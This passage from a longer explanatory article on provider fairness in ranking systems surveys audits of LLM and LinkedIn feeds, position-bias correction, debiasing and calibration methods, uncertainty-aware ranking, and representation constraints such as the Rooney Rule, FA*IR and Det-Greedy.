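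Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9% of the posts in the X pool but about 27% of those the models picked. Right-leaning authors' share fell from 43.4% to about 39%. The left's advantage depended heavily on the instruction. It was greatest when the team asked for controversial posts and almost disappeared when they asked for popular ones. Gender differences were smaller and inconsistent. Women's share of Claude's picks was about four percentage points lower than their share of the pool, while their share of the OpenAI and Google models' picks was one or two points higher.

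The models chose from a fixed pool, so these gaps arose in the selection, but they aren't proof of prejudice against conservatives. The models were much more likely to pick polarised posts and posts about news, and left-leaning authors may have written more of these. Authors whose politics the team could not infer also lost five points, perhaps because they posted less about politics. The study did not measure which posts real readers would have wanted, so it doesn't show whether the models passed over more relevant posts. Most people who post on X are not journalists.

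X began ranking its feeds with its own model, Grok, in late 2025, but Grok was not among the three models in the study. The team also left out likes and a reader's interests, which a live feed would normally use.

In November 2025, members of the professional network LinkedIn ran their own tests. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, reports that Lucy Ferguson changed her first name to Luke for 24 hours and views of her posts rose by 818% compared with the previous week. Rosie Taylor changed only her gender setting and reached 220% more people. But Cass Cooper's visibility fell after a similar change, which Cooper attributed to appearing to be a Black man. A reporter for the news agency AFP also reached more people after she switched her gender setting to male, according to a story carried by SpaceDaily.

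LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, Sakshi Jain, replied that the company's systems do not use age, race or gender to decide who sees a post, but do use signals such as a member's position, industry, network and activity. Jain also objected that comparing two snapshots is unreliable because the amount of content on the site keeps changing.

The objection is a good one, because a single post can reach many times more people than the one before it, whatever the author's gender. Members with dramatic results were also more likely to publicise them, and posts about the experiment may have attracted attention simply because of their topic. Readers can also see a new name, so any real increase could come from their choices instead of the ranking. A better test would have several hundred members publish comparable posts while a random half of them changed their gender setting.

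But even if Jain is right that the feed doesn't use gender, it could still produce a gender gap. Hinchliffe points out that men's advantages in business would carry over to a feed that rewards senior positions and large networks. In The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*, Carol Kulik of the University of South Australia accepts that LinkedIn did not design its algorithm to suppress any group, but expects it to respond to gendered language because business language is "very male". LinkedIn could test for a gap by comparing the exposure of women and men whose posts are similar, then check how much its use of position and network adds to any gap it finds.

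### Gaps from supply and gaps from ranking

A group may get little total exposure because it has few providers, or because each of them gets less than other providers do. Readers can directly compare a group's share of the pool with its share of the top ten in the music and social media studies.

| Group | Share of the pool | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Women among solo artists on Last.fm | 23% | 25% |
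| Left-leaning authors on X | 18% | 27% |
| Right-leaning authors on X | 43% | 39% |

Women had far fewer than half of the places on Last.fm because far fewer than half of the artists were women. The average woman got about 12% more places than the average man. A rule of equal exposure, which gives each group the same average, would therefore slightly reduce women's share, unless women ranked lower within the top ten. For women to get half of all recommendations, there would have to be more women artists, or each woman would need much more exposure than each man.

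On X, by contrast, the supply of posts cannot explain why the left gained exposure and the right lost it. Supply cannot explain the TaskRabbit gaps either, because the team compared workers with similar records who appeared in the same searches. Tests with matched résumés are designed so that any consistent gap comes from the model, and in the newest ranking audit any gap was too small to detect.

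But supply can depend on past rankings. Hannák and colleagues could not count workers who had closed their accounts before the study. Suppose a site starts with 50 women and 50 men and ranks 20 of the women so low that they get no work and leave. Women are then 30 of the 80 remaining workers, or 38%. If those 30 rank as high as the men, a researcher who examined the site only at that point would find no gap in ranking and would attribute women's low share entirely to supply.

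## The view that the relevance estimate should be corrected

If position or prejudice has distorted a relevance score, the most direct remedy is to correct the score and keep sorting by it. This view accepts the Probability Ranking Principle and objects only to the scores used to apply it. Its main attraction is that nobody has to accept a worse list for the sake of fairness, because a wrong score harms users as well as providers.

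Suppose artist A pleases 50% of listeners and artist B pleases 60%, but a music site happened to put A first. If 63% of listeners look at the second place, A gets 50 clicks from every 100 listeners and B gets 38, so a site that ranks by clicks will keep A on top. If the site knew the true figures, it would put B first. B's clicks would rise from 38 to 60 and the total from 88 to 92. Listeners would find more music they like, and A would lose only the extra clicks it got from happening to be placed first.

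People who prefer another remedy also have reason to want more accurate relevance scores. For example, a rule that makes exposure proportional to relevance will carry any error in those scores into the exposure people receive.

### Dividing each click by the chance that someone looked

The standard correction for position bias is inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability that a user looks at the place an item is in. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, showed how to train a search engine on clicks in this way. If only half of users look at a certain place, an item there gets about half the clicks it would get if everyone looked, so each of its clicks should count as two. Morik and colleagues use this version to estimate an item's average relevance:

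estimated relevance(*d*) = (1/*n*) × sum over *n* users of click(*d*)/*p*(*d*)

Here click(*d*) is 1 if the user clicked on item *d* and 0 otherwise, and *p*(*d*) is the probability that the user looked at the place where *d* appeared. If a share *r* of users want the item, the expected number of clicks per user is *r* × *p*. Dividing by *p* leaves *r*, so on average the estimate no longer depends on where past lists put the item.

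The method needs every relevant item to have some chance of being seen, since no weight can help an item that never gets a click. The site also has to know this chance, called the propensity, for each place in the ranking. Joachims and colleagues estimated propensities on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one from a random place in the first 21 and compared how often users clicked on the same article in different places. Near the bottom, the estimated propensity was about 0.12 of its value in first place, so a click there counted for about eight clicks at the top. A ranking method trained on 21 days of weighted clicks then did significantly better than the engine's hand-tuned one.

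Such large weights make the estimates unstable when there are few clicks. In the team's simulations, ignoring position bias worked better on small datasets. As the data grew, the weighted method approached the quality of a system trained on complete expert judgements, while the unweighted one barely improved. A site can cap the weights to get steadier estimates, but this reintroduces some of the position bias.

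### What the weighting leaves behind

In the earlier example of two equally appealing artists, the one in second place gets 0.63 clicks for every click the leader gets. Dividing the second artist's clicks by 0.63 makes the two tie, so the site can alternate them and give each 50% of the clicks, and an early lead no longer sustains itself. The correction also worked in a simulation by Morik and colleagues with 30 news articles, where the average error of raw click counts stayed at around 0.25 and the error of the weighted estimates approached zero.

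But if 10% of the listeners who would otherwise click on B refuse because she is a woman, the weighting raises her figure only to 0.9, so she stays second.

Correcting the estimate can even make B worse off on average. When the site sorted by raw clicks, B gained the permanent lead by luck in 38% of cases, and her share of clicks averaged 45%. With weighted clicks, the site's estimates eventually reach 1 for A and 0.9 for B. If it sorts strictly by those estimates, B ends up second in every case, with 36% of the clicks, because she can no longer gain a lucky lead that offsets listeners' prejudice.

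Joachims and colleagues do allow for some errors in clicks. Users may skip a relevant result or click on an irrelevant one, and the method will still find the best ranking with enough data, as long as users who look at a result are more likely to click on it if it is relevant. But their proof assumes that the error rates depend only on relevance. Prejudice breaks this assumption, because listeners skip B more often than an equally relevant man.

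The arithmetic for correcting prejudice is just as simple. Dividing B's 0.9 by the 90% of interested listeners who are willing to click on her gives 1. Finding out that the figure is 90% is harder. A site can move an article from first place to tenth and measure the change in clicks, but it can't as easily present the same artist as a man. It could hide names and photos from a random sample of users and compare their clicks with everyone else's, although that would miss any prejudice triggered by other details, such as a singer's voice. Without such an experiment, the site has to judge whether B's lower figure is an error or reflects a real difference in appeal.

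The claim that users gain is also weaker when the correction is for prejudice. If the site treated the artists as equals and alternated them, it would get about 1% fewer clicks than if it always put A first, because some listeners refuse B. Users gain from this correction only if their benefit is measured by latent relevance, which excludes prejudice. A company that judges its recommender by clicks has a commercial reason to correct for position bias but not for prejudice.

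### Taking group information out of the scores

Other methods act on societal bias more directly by making scores independent of the provider's group. Deleting gender from the data is not enough, because a model can infer it from other details. Adversarial learning is a stronger method, in which a second model is trained to predict each provider's group from what the first model has computed about them. The first model is penalised when these predictions are accurate, which pushes it to discard information that reveals the group.

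In the earlier hiring example, this would give men and women with the same qualifications the same score of 0.27, instead of 0.30 and 0.24. That is the right outcome if prejudice explains the whole gap. But the method would also remove any real difference, along with useful information that reveals gender. Membership of a society for women engineers, for instance, may indicate both an applicant's gender and her commitment to engineering.

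Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, imagine a university admissions officer who believes that private tutors raise the test scores of wealthy applicants. They think it better for the officer to state how likely each level of merit is, given an applicant's score and family wealth, than to subtract points from those applicants' scores by hand. Subtracting points is simpler, but stating the probabilities lets other people examine and dispute the assumption. The researchers accept that the ranking will be unfair to a group if the stated probabilities are biased against it.

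### Penalising a model for favouring one group

A site can use group information during training, instead of removing it, to check whether the model makes more mistakes at one group's expense. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, tested this on a large recommender in live use at Google. They took pairs of items from different groups and measured how often the model had ranked the item the user clicked above the other. Under their criterion, this rate should be the same whichever group the clicked item comes from.

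To measure this without position bias, the team showed a small sample of users two randomly chosen relevant items in the second and third places, in random order. They also compared clicks that led to similar amounts of engagement afterwards, so that clickbait would not be counted as a real preference. The group of concern, which they do not name, made up about 0.2% of all items. The model ranked the clicked item correctly 35.6% more often when it came from outside this group than when it came from inside.

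The team then added a penalty to the model's training:

training loss = prediction error + |correlation between *M* and *G*|

For each pair, *M* is the model's score for the clicked item minus its score for the other item. *G* is 1 if the clicked item belongs to the small group and −1 if it does not. If *M* tends to be larger when the clicked item is from outside the group, *M* and *G* are negatively correlated, and training pushes the correlation towards zero.

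The penalty reduced the advantage of other items from 35.6% to 2.6%, partly because the model became less accurate about those items. Overall engagement did not change in most of the live tests, but this is weak evidence that the method does little harm, because a group with 0.2% of the items could hardly affect the total. A practical advantage is that the system needs group labels only for a sample of items during training, and none when it ranks.

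Beutel and colleagues treat clicks as true preferences, so a listener who avoids B out of prejudice counts as someone who prefers A. But their criterion can offset prejudice indirectly. Suppose a site shows everyone the same ranking of the two artists. If A is always first, the ranking is right whenever a listener chooses A and wrong whenever a listener chooses B. It can be right equally often for both choices only if each artist is first half the time, however many listeners choose each one. B therefore gets equal exposure despite the prejudice, but she would also get it if fewer people liked her music.

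The live test showed a similar effect. Before the penalty, the model ranked the small group's items above others about as often as users preferred them, and afterwards it did so more often. The method changes how the model computes its scores, but its effect is close to that of an exposure rule.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its scores match the observed rates, so that users want 30% of the items with a score of 0.30. Group-wise calibration requires this within each group. It can correct scores that are too low because of how a model handles limited data. In an earlier example, a woman who pleased 60% of her listeners scored only 0.45 because just ten people had listened to her. If the site found that women with this score usually please 60% of new listeners, it could raise their scores to 0.60.

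But calibration compares scores with what users did, including anything they did out of prejudice. In the hiring example, scores of 0.30 for men and 0.24 for women are already calibrated, because recruiters hired at those rates.

Calibration also does not ensure that a ranking treats both groups' good items equally well. Beutel and colleagues prove this with a model that gives every item its group's average click rate. The scores are calibrated for both groups, but every item from the more popular group ranks above every item from the other, even when a user would have chosen an item from the less popular group.

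### Ranking that allows for uncertainty

A system that knows little about a group may give everyone in it nearly the same middling score. These scores can be correct on average and still keep the group's best members off the top of the list. Two methods deal with this by changing how the system uses uncertain scores.

Singh and colleagues start from two products with average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8 stars, based on ten reviews each. The ratings are weak evidence that the first product is better, so they consider it very unfair to rank it first every time. They propose that for each provider *x* and each number of places *k*:

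P(*x* is in the first *k* places) ≥ *φ* × P(*x* is among the *k* best)

The number *φ* lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the rule is fully fair in their sense. A system can meet the fully fair rule with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value of merit for each provider and sorts by these values, with new draws for every list. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the product with 3.9 stars has about a 59% chance of being the better one, so it should come first in 59% of lists. With 1,000 reviews each, the figure would be 99%.

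The team tested the approach with film ratings and with a paper recommender at a 2020 conference, where half of the users got the fairer rankings. They report that high levels of fairness made the rankings only slightly less useful to users. The loss can be much greater, however, when a system has far more information about one group than another. In their example, a job portal recommends one person for a post and has identified one excellent majority candidate. Its data also show that one minority candidate is slightly better and the others are unsuitable, but not which one is better. If there are ten minority candidates, the fair rule recommends each of them 10% of the time. The employer then gets a suitable person only 10% of the time, whereas recommending the majority candidate would always provide one. Singh and colleagues see a benefit in this, because the portal has a strong reason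 to learn more about minority candidates, though employers bear much of the loss until it does.

Rastogi and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, compare groups instead. They imagine a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The model has good information about the 10,000 majority applicants and gives 1,000 of them a 0.9 probability of being qualified and the rest 0.01. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives them all 0.1, which is correct on average, since 200 of them are qualified. If staff read the applications from the highest score down, they will fill the class before they reach any minority applicants.

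Their remedy, Equal-Opportunity Ranking, tries to find the same share of each group's relevant members by every point in the list. For a group *g* and the first *k* places:

share found = (sum of probabilities for members of *g* in the first *k* places) ÷ (sum of probabilities for all members of *g*)

At each step, the system compares the highest-scoring remaining person from each group and adds whichever one leaves the two shares closer together. In a smaller example, a clinic seeking patients for a medical trial has detailed test results for 17 patients but not for another eight. Based on each patient's probability of being eligible, the expected number of eligible patients is four in each group. The two most likely tested patients each have a probability of 0.9, and the two most likely untested patients each have 0.6.

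| Place | Patient added | Probability of being eligible | Share of tested group found | Share of untested group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untested | 0.6 | 0% | 15% |
| 2 | Tested | 0.9 | 22.5% | 15% |
| 3 | Untested | 0.6 | 22.5% | 30% |
| 4 | Tested | 0.9 | 45% | 30% |

Sorting by probability would fill all four places with tested patients and find 83% of that group's eligible members but none of the other group's. The fairer list contains 3.0 eligible patients on average instead of 3.3. When staff examine more people from the less familiar group, they also collect data that can improve later predictions.

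The correction adds more work in the college example. If staff sorted applications by score, they would need to read about 560 to find 500 qualified students. To find the same share of qualified students in both groups, they would need to read about 1,300, including 840 from the minority. That may be reasonable for a college that decides once a year, but a recruiter who reads only the first page of search results might never find enough candidates.

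Rastogi and Joachims assume that the scores are calibrated within each group and that the people who review the candidates are unbiased, but their formula gives some protection against prejudice in the scores. Suppose prejudice lowers every untested patient's probability by a tenth, so that 0.6 becomes 0.54 and the group's total falls from 4 to 3.6. The first untested patient still adds 0.54/3.6, or 15%, and the ranking stays the same. Any reduction by the same proportion across a group cancels out, whether it comes from prejudice or from a real difference. Prejudice that affects only some members of a group can still change the ranking. For example, women whose résumés reveal their gender could rank below other women.

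Singh and colleagues' rule lacks this protection because it compares providers directly. Once A's figure is known to be 1 and B's 0.9, the rule puts B second in every list.

### Whether a corrected score measures what providers deserve

In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega question whether relevance is a good measure of worthiness, meaning how much attention a provider deserves. Relevance inferred from clicks reflects an item's value to the people searching. A job seeker benefits from attention from employers likely to hire them, while employers benefit from seeing qualified candidates who are likely to stay. Scores based on these two aims can differ.

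They set out five criteria that relevance scores should meet before anyone uses them to allocate exposure. They tested these with simulated clicks on two artificial datasets and a set of Wikimedia articles, with 50,000 items in each. The simulated users looked more often at higher-ranked items, and the system corrected for this with inverse propensity weighting.

| Criterion | What it requires | Result on all three datasets |
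|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Worthier items get higher scores | Met |
| Consistency | Scores settle down as data accumulate | Met |
| Stability | Scores change little when training is repeated | Met |
| Comparability | Ratios between scores match ratios of worthiness | Met for groups, not for individual items |
| Availability | Every item has an unbiased score | Not met |

Comparability matters most for proportional exposure. A system can sort applicants correctly if its relevance estimates put them in the right order, but to give them proportional exposure, it also needs accurate estimates of how much better one applicant is than another. For individual items, the team tested comparability with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree fully and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations between true and inferred relevance were 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27, all below the team's minimum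 of 0.3.

These figures also give reason to doubt the credibility result. The scores met the criterion because the typical score rose with each level of true relevance, but a correlation of 0.09 means that the order of individual items was almost random. Higher average scores for good applicants do little to help a job applicant whose own score is mostly noise.

The failure on availability is less serious than it looks. The model gave every item a score, but the scores were distributed differently from the true relevance levels. This was almost inevitable, because the scores could take any value, while the true levels were a few whole numbers.

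The success at group level is also limited. In the artificial data, the two groups had nearly equal relevance by design. The simulated users had position bias but no prejudice, and the experiment shows that even then, clicks corrected for position can be a poor guide to what an individual provider deserves. It does not test whether group averages would remain accurate if users avoided one group.

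### Asking language models to avoid bias

When a language model produces the ranking, a site can try to correct it by giving the model an instruction. This takes little effort and doesn't require access to the model's internal workings, but two 2026 studies suggest that the results are unreliable. Both studies tested fairness to users, so they are only indirect evidence about fairness to providers.

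Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, asked three small models to recommend jobs and news. The prompts included a user's history and referred to the person with a pronoun, a role such as "a senior citizen", or "this user". They compared recommendations for the same history with and without the clue to gender or age, then measured how much the clue's effect differed between groups. They repeated the test with three instructions to avoid bias.

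In the best case, an instruction reduced the differences between age groups in job recommendations by 74% on one measure. But with Google's Gemma 2, all three instructions increased gender differences in job recommendations. On a related measure, the gap rose from 0.06 to between 0.17 and 0.18.

The models could also over-adjust. When the prompt warned specifically against gender bias and called the user "her", the models recommended many more stories about women, such as women's sports and achievements. The recommendations for "him" and "them" changed little. Such a warning would not necessarily help women journalists, because a story about a woman may have a male author. It could also reduce the exposure of women who report on other subjects.

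A more elaborate method, FACTER, updates its prompt as it runs. It flags a violation when a measure of error and unfairness exceeds a threshold. The unfairness part grows when people with similar histories but different gender, age or occupation get very different recommendations. If the same pattern recurs, FACTER adds a warning to the prompt, for example to avoid recommending romance films to women. Each violation also raises the threshold 5% of the way towards the score that exceeded it.

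FACTER's developers reported that violations on a set of film ratings fell from 112 to 5. Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing FACTER*, rebuilt the system as closely as they could without some details of the original. In their tests, most of the apparent improvement came from the moving threshold, which was more lenient than a fixed one. Violations fell from about 43 to 9 with the moving threshold, but only to 35 with a fixed one. On Amazon reviews, violations fell from 108 to 3 with the moving threshold and rose slightly to 111 with the fixed one.

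Miró López-Feliu and colleagues also asked the model to rank a fixed list of 40 films, which is closer to how a search engine works. With the fixed threshold, there were about 61 violations with no fairness instruction, 56 with a simple, unchanging instruction, and 60 with FACTER. FACTER's repeated warnings therefore had no clear benefit over a simple request to be fair.

Both studies used models with seven to nine billion parameters. The best current models are far more capable and may follow such instructions better. But an instruction to ignore gender can't make up for experience that a woman never had the chance to gain. If her career is shorter because earlier employers turned her away, a model can disregard her name completely and still rank her below a man with a longer career.

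## The view that groups should be guaranteed places in the list

Correcting a score for prejudice requires an estimate of how much the prejudice lowered it, and sites rarely have one. In *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020) find weaknesses in some ways around this. Training people to overcome their own bias has had limited success, and rescaling scores afterwards fails if an evaluator is openly hostile to a group and gives its members extremely low scores.

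A representation constraint doesn't require measuring how much prejudice has lowered a group's scores. If the first ten places must include at least four women, that guarantee holds whether prejudice lowered women's scores by 5% or 50%. Anyone who knows the candidates' gender can check that the rule was followed by counting, whereas checking a corrected score means examining the data and the model. Supporters who don't value a diverse list for its own sake can still argue that guaranteed places give users better candidates when scores are prejudiced.

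### The Rooney Rule

The best-known rule of this kind is the Rooney Rule, from American football. In 2002, after widespread concern that few head coaches were African American, the National Football League (NFL) began requiring teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head-coach vacancy. Celis and colleagues report that African Americans' share of coaches rose from 6% to 22% by 2006, though other changes may have contributed. According to *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020), the NFL raised the minimum to two candidates in 2020. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) lists Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Pinterest among the companies that adopted versions of the rule.

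Kleinberg and Raghavan asked when such a rule improves a shortlist. In their model, two groups have the same distribution of latent relevance, but a hiring committee undervalues everyone in one group by the same factor:

observed score = *β* × latent relevance

*β* is 1 when there is no prejudice and gets closer to 0 as prejudice grows. (Kleinberg and Raghavan divide by a number above 1, which is equivalent.) The rule changes the outcome only when the committee would otherwise choose all its finalists from the favoured group. The committee must then replace its lowest-ranked finalist with the best candidate from the other group. It thinks this candidate is worse than the one replaced, and the rule helps if the committee is wrong about this often enough and by enough.

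Whether the guarantee produces an average gain depends on the size of each group and on how rare outstanding candidates are. Suppose the chance that a candidate's latent relevance exceeds *t* is 1/*t*², and the committee picks two finalists from a large pool. Under Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula, guaranteeing one woman a place produces an average gain when *β* is below about 0.54 if there are as many women as men, and below about 0.35 if there are half as many. With one woman for every four men, the rule never produces an average gain, however strong the prejudice, because it reserves half the places for a fifth of the candidates. Longer shortlists make the condition easier to meet.

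These results are relevant to the objection that guaranteed places stigmatise the people who receive them. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the concern that a rule may bring in weaker candidates and so reinforce the stereotype it was meant to counter, but *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* cites research in which meeting people who contradict a stereotype reduced bias. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the minimum suits the pool of candidates. Meeting an excellent candidate gives a committee that expected a mediocre one a reason to change its mind, but this may not happen often if the committee has to fill half its shortlist from a very small group.

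Some stigma could remain even with a well-chosen minimum. The rule's openness makes it easy to check, but employers who know about the rule may suspect that any woman near the top owes her place to it, even one who would have been there anyway.

### Restoring the order of six candidates

The same model applies to a ranking. Suppose three men have latent relevance of 10, 8 and 6, three women have 9, 7 and 5, and *β* is 0.6. The women's scores are then 5.4, 4.2 and 3.0, so sorting by score puts all three men first. Suppose a rule then requires that, for every *k*, women get at least half of the first *k* places, rounded down. The first place has no minimum, so the best man keeps it. The second must go to a woman, the third can go to either group, and the pattern repeats down the list.

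| Place | Sorted by score | Latent relevance | With the rule | Latent relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 10 | Man | 10 |
| 2 | Man | 8 | Woman | 9 |
| 3 | Man | 6 | Man | 8 |
| 4 | Woman | 9 | Woman | 7 |
| 5 | Woman | 7 | Man | 6 |
| 6 | Woman | 5 | Woman | 5 |

The rule restores the true order. It raises the DCG of the top three, measured by latent relevance, from 18.05 to 19.68, or by 9%. If the site used its own scores to measure DCG, however, it would see a fall of 3.5%, from 18.05 to 17.41. An ordinary test of the rule could therefore show a loss to users when they had in fact gained. (If the women's scores were accurate, the loss would be real.)

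The rule works here because multiplying every woman's relevance by the same *β* leaves the women in the right order among themselves, and the men are also in the right order. Only the interleaving of the two groups is wrong, and the minimum corrects that. The rule would restore the true order in this example for any *β* between 0 and 1.

Celis and colleagues prove a general version in their Theorem 3.1. For any set of candidates, there are minimum numbers for each group that make the constrained ranking as good as the best possible one, however strong the prejudice is. The minimum for the first *k* places is the number of the group's members who hold those places in the true ranking. A site doesn't know the true ranking, so it needs some other way to choose the minimums.

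The theorem also assumes that every member of the group is marked down by the same factor. If only the best woman's profile reveals her gender, her score falls from 9 to 5.4, while the other two women keep their scores of 7 and 5. A minimum for women doesn't correct the order among them, so the rule gives second place to the woman with 7, and the best woman comes fourth. She would have been fifth without the rule, so she gains a place, but the latent DCG of the top three falls slightly, from 18.55 to 18.42.

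Evaluators may also judge one group less precisely, without judging it more harshly on average. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) treats this imprecision as a separate source of discrimination. The imprecision can also put a group's members in the wrong order.

### How many places to guarantee

If both groups have the same distribution of latent relevance, a site can choose reasonable minimums from the size of each group alone. Let *m*<sub>a</sub> be the number of candidates in the favoured group and *m*<sub>b</sub> the number in the other. Celis and colleagues show in Theorem 3.2 that the true ranking has, on average, this many members of the second group in its first *k* places:

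*k* × *m*<sub>b</sub>/(*m*<sub>a</sub> + *m*<sub>b</sub>)

This is the group's share of the pool. It does not depend on *β*, and it holds for any continuous distribution of relevance, because knowing a candidate's group then gives no information about their place in the true order. With 750 men and 250 women, the first 100 places should include 25 women on average. The true number varies from pool to pool and would be between 17 and 33 about 19 times in 20, so a fixed minimum of 25 will often be slightly wrong.

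These errors usually do little harm, because the rule tends to swap candidates of similar relevance. Theorem 3.3 shows that when relevance is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the proportional rule achieves nearly the best possible value, and the loss becomes proportionally smaller as the list gets longer.

Suppose a company wants 100 people from a pool of 500 men and 500 women, and *β* is 0.7. No woman can score above 0.7, but about 150 men do, so the company picks 100 men, whose latent relevance averages 0.90. If half the places are guaranteed to women, the company picks the best 50 from each group and the average rises to 0.95. A company that knew everyone's latent relevance could do no better on average.

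Real groups seldom have identical distributions, so Celis and colleagues tested the rule on scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The data covered about 287,000 men, with a mean score of 30.8, and 98,000 women, with a mean of 21.2. In simulations, they treated these scores as latent relevance and multiplied the women's scores by a factor *β* of one quarter, one half or 1. They drew 1,000 candidates at a time and ranked the top 100.

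With *β* at a quarter or a half, minimums up to women's share of the pool raised the list's latent value, and a well-chosen minimum brought it close to the best possible. With no prejudice, the rule made little difference unless the minimum was very high. This is a practical argument for guaranteed places, since a moderate minimum could help a lot if there is prejudice and would do little harm if there isn't.

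Another simulation gives more reason for caution. Celis and colleagues assumed that the exam understated women's ability, for instance because more girls than boys have to leave school early. To get latent scores, they raised women's scores until both groups had the same mean. They then filled 10,000 places. Without a minimum share for women, women got about 10% of the places. A minimum between 11% and 19.4% raised the average latent score of those admitted, and the best minimum was 15%.

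But women were 25% of the exam's candidates, so a proportional minimum would have lowered the average, probably because women's scores were less spread out. Their standard deviation was about 42 after the adjustment, compared with 52 for men, which would leave fewer women among the very highest scorers. Equal averages are therefore not enough to justify proportional places at the top, and a site that is unsure about the distributions might do better with a lower minimum.

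In 2018 the institutes instead added seats for women until women made up at least 14% of each course, so no man lost a place. A search engine can't do the same, because only one result can be ranked first.

### FA\*IR, which allows for chance

Even a fair process won't produce exactly proportional numbers in every short list. If men and women are equally likely to fill each place, the first three will all be men one time in eight. Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues (2017) therefore designed FA\*IR, an algorithm that adjusts the ranking only when a group's numbers are too low to explain by chance.

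The site first chooses a minimum share *p* for one protected group. This might come from a law, such as Spain's requirement that women make up 40% of candidates in larger voting districts, or from a voluntary commitment. For each *k*, the algorithm then uses a binomial test, which treats every place as a coin toss that gives the place to the protected group with probability *p*:

P(*x* or fewer in *k* places) = sum over *i* from 0 to *x* of C(*k*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *i*)

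C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* places out of *k*. If this probability is 10% or less, *x* is too few. With *p* at 50%, the chance of no women in three places is 12.5%, which passes, but the chance of none in four is 6.25%, so the first four places must include at least one woman. Repeating the calculation gives a table of minimum numbers.

| Minimum share *p* | First 3 places | First 4 | First 5 | First 7 | First 9 | First 10 | First 12 |
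|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

FA\*IR puts the protected candidates and everyone else in separate lists, each sorted by score. It then fills the ranking from the top. If the protected group would otherwise fall below the table's minimum, the next place goes to its highest-scoring remaining member. If not, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from either list.

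Zehlike and colleagues illustrate the test with searches on XING, a job site used mostly in German-speaking countries. In January 2017, a search for copywriters listed six men before the first woman, and a search for economists listed one woman followed by nine men. Women made up 27% of the first 40 results in both searches. With *p* at 40%, the copywriter list fails the test at the fifth place and the economist list at the ninth.

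A site that tests every place in a long list has many chances to reject a fair ranking by accident. FA\*IR therefore applies a stricter test at each place, which keeps the overall chance of rejecting a fair ranking at 10%. For a list of 100 with *p* at 50%, it treats the number of group members as too low only if chance would produce a number that low no more than about 2% of the time. This makes the minimums lower than those in the table.

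A test that allows for chance also allows some prejudice. In the example of the six candidates, FA\*IR would change nothing with *p* at 50%, even under the table's minimums, because the test allows three men in a row and the best woman is already in fourth place. The algorithm works better on long lists, but users pay most attention to the first few places.

Zehlike and colleagues also looked at who loses when the algorithm moves other people up. They ranked 1,000 people from an American data set of criminal-risk scores, starting with those least likely to reoffend. With *p* at 50%, African Americans' share of the list rose from 25% to 46%, and a scaled version of DCG fell by only 1.4%. But one person dropped 319 places, more than anyone else. A seemingly small average loss for users can therefore come with a large loss for one of the people ranked. If the scores were biased, part of that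 drop may only have removed an undeserved advantage.

FA\*IR can't determine whether a group's low scores rest on unreasonable grounds. Zehlike and colleagues expect the site to have already decided that they do. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, notes that FA\*IR treats differences in groups' scores as a product of their circumstances, and that its minimums don't take merit into account. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, add that FA\*IR's test sets no upper limit, so a list made up entirely of women would pass.

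### Det-Greedy and overlapping groups

LinkedIn developed a stricter method that sets both a minimum and a maximum. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, call it Det-Greedy, short for "deterministic greedy". If a group's target share is *p*, then for every *k*:

*p* × *k*, rounded down ≤ group members in the first *k* places ≤ *p* × *k*, rounded up

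At each place in the list, Det-Greedy checks whether any group is about to fall below its minimum. If so, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that have not reached their maximum. With a target of 50%, a list of ten must include exactly five women, whereas FA\*IR's table would allow three. Det-Greedy restores the true order of the six candidates with prejudiced scores.

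Det-Greedy always meets the minimums with up to three groups, but can miss them with four. Suppose two groups each have a target of 40% and two others 10%. If the best candidates from the two small groups score highest, Det-Greedy gives them the first two places. Both large groups should have a member in the first three places, but only one of those places is left. Geyik and colleagues also describe a slower method that looks ahead and always meets the minimums.

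A site that takes overlaps into account already has four groups when it crosses two genders with two ethnic categories. Separate minimums for women and for minorities would avoid the problem but could leave some of those four groups with no places. If half of ten places must go to women and half to minorities, a list of five white women and five minority men would satisfy both rules, as would one of five minority women and five white men. Celis and colleagues assume that someone in two disadvantaged groups suffers both kinds of prejudice, so two factors of 0.8 would reduce a minority woman's score to 0.64 of her latent relevance.

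*Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) argues for separate minimums for each combination of groups. That closes the gap, but it also makes the groups smaller, which can push their first guaranteed place far down the list. With Det-Greedy's rounding, a group that makes up 5% of the pool has no guaranteed place until position 20.

### LinkedIn's test and rollout

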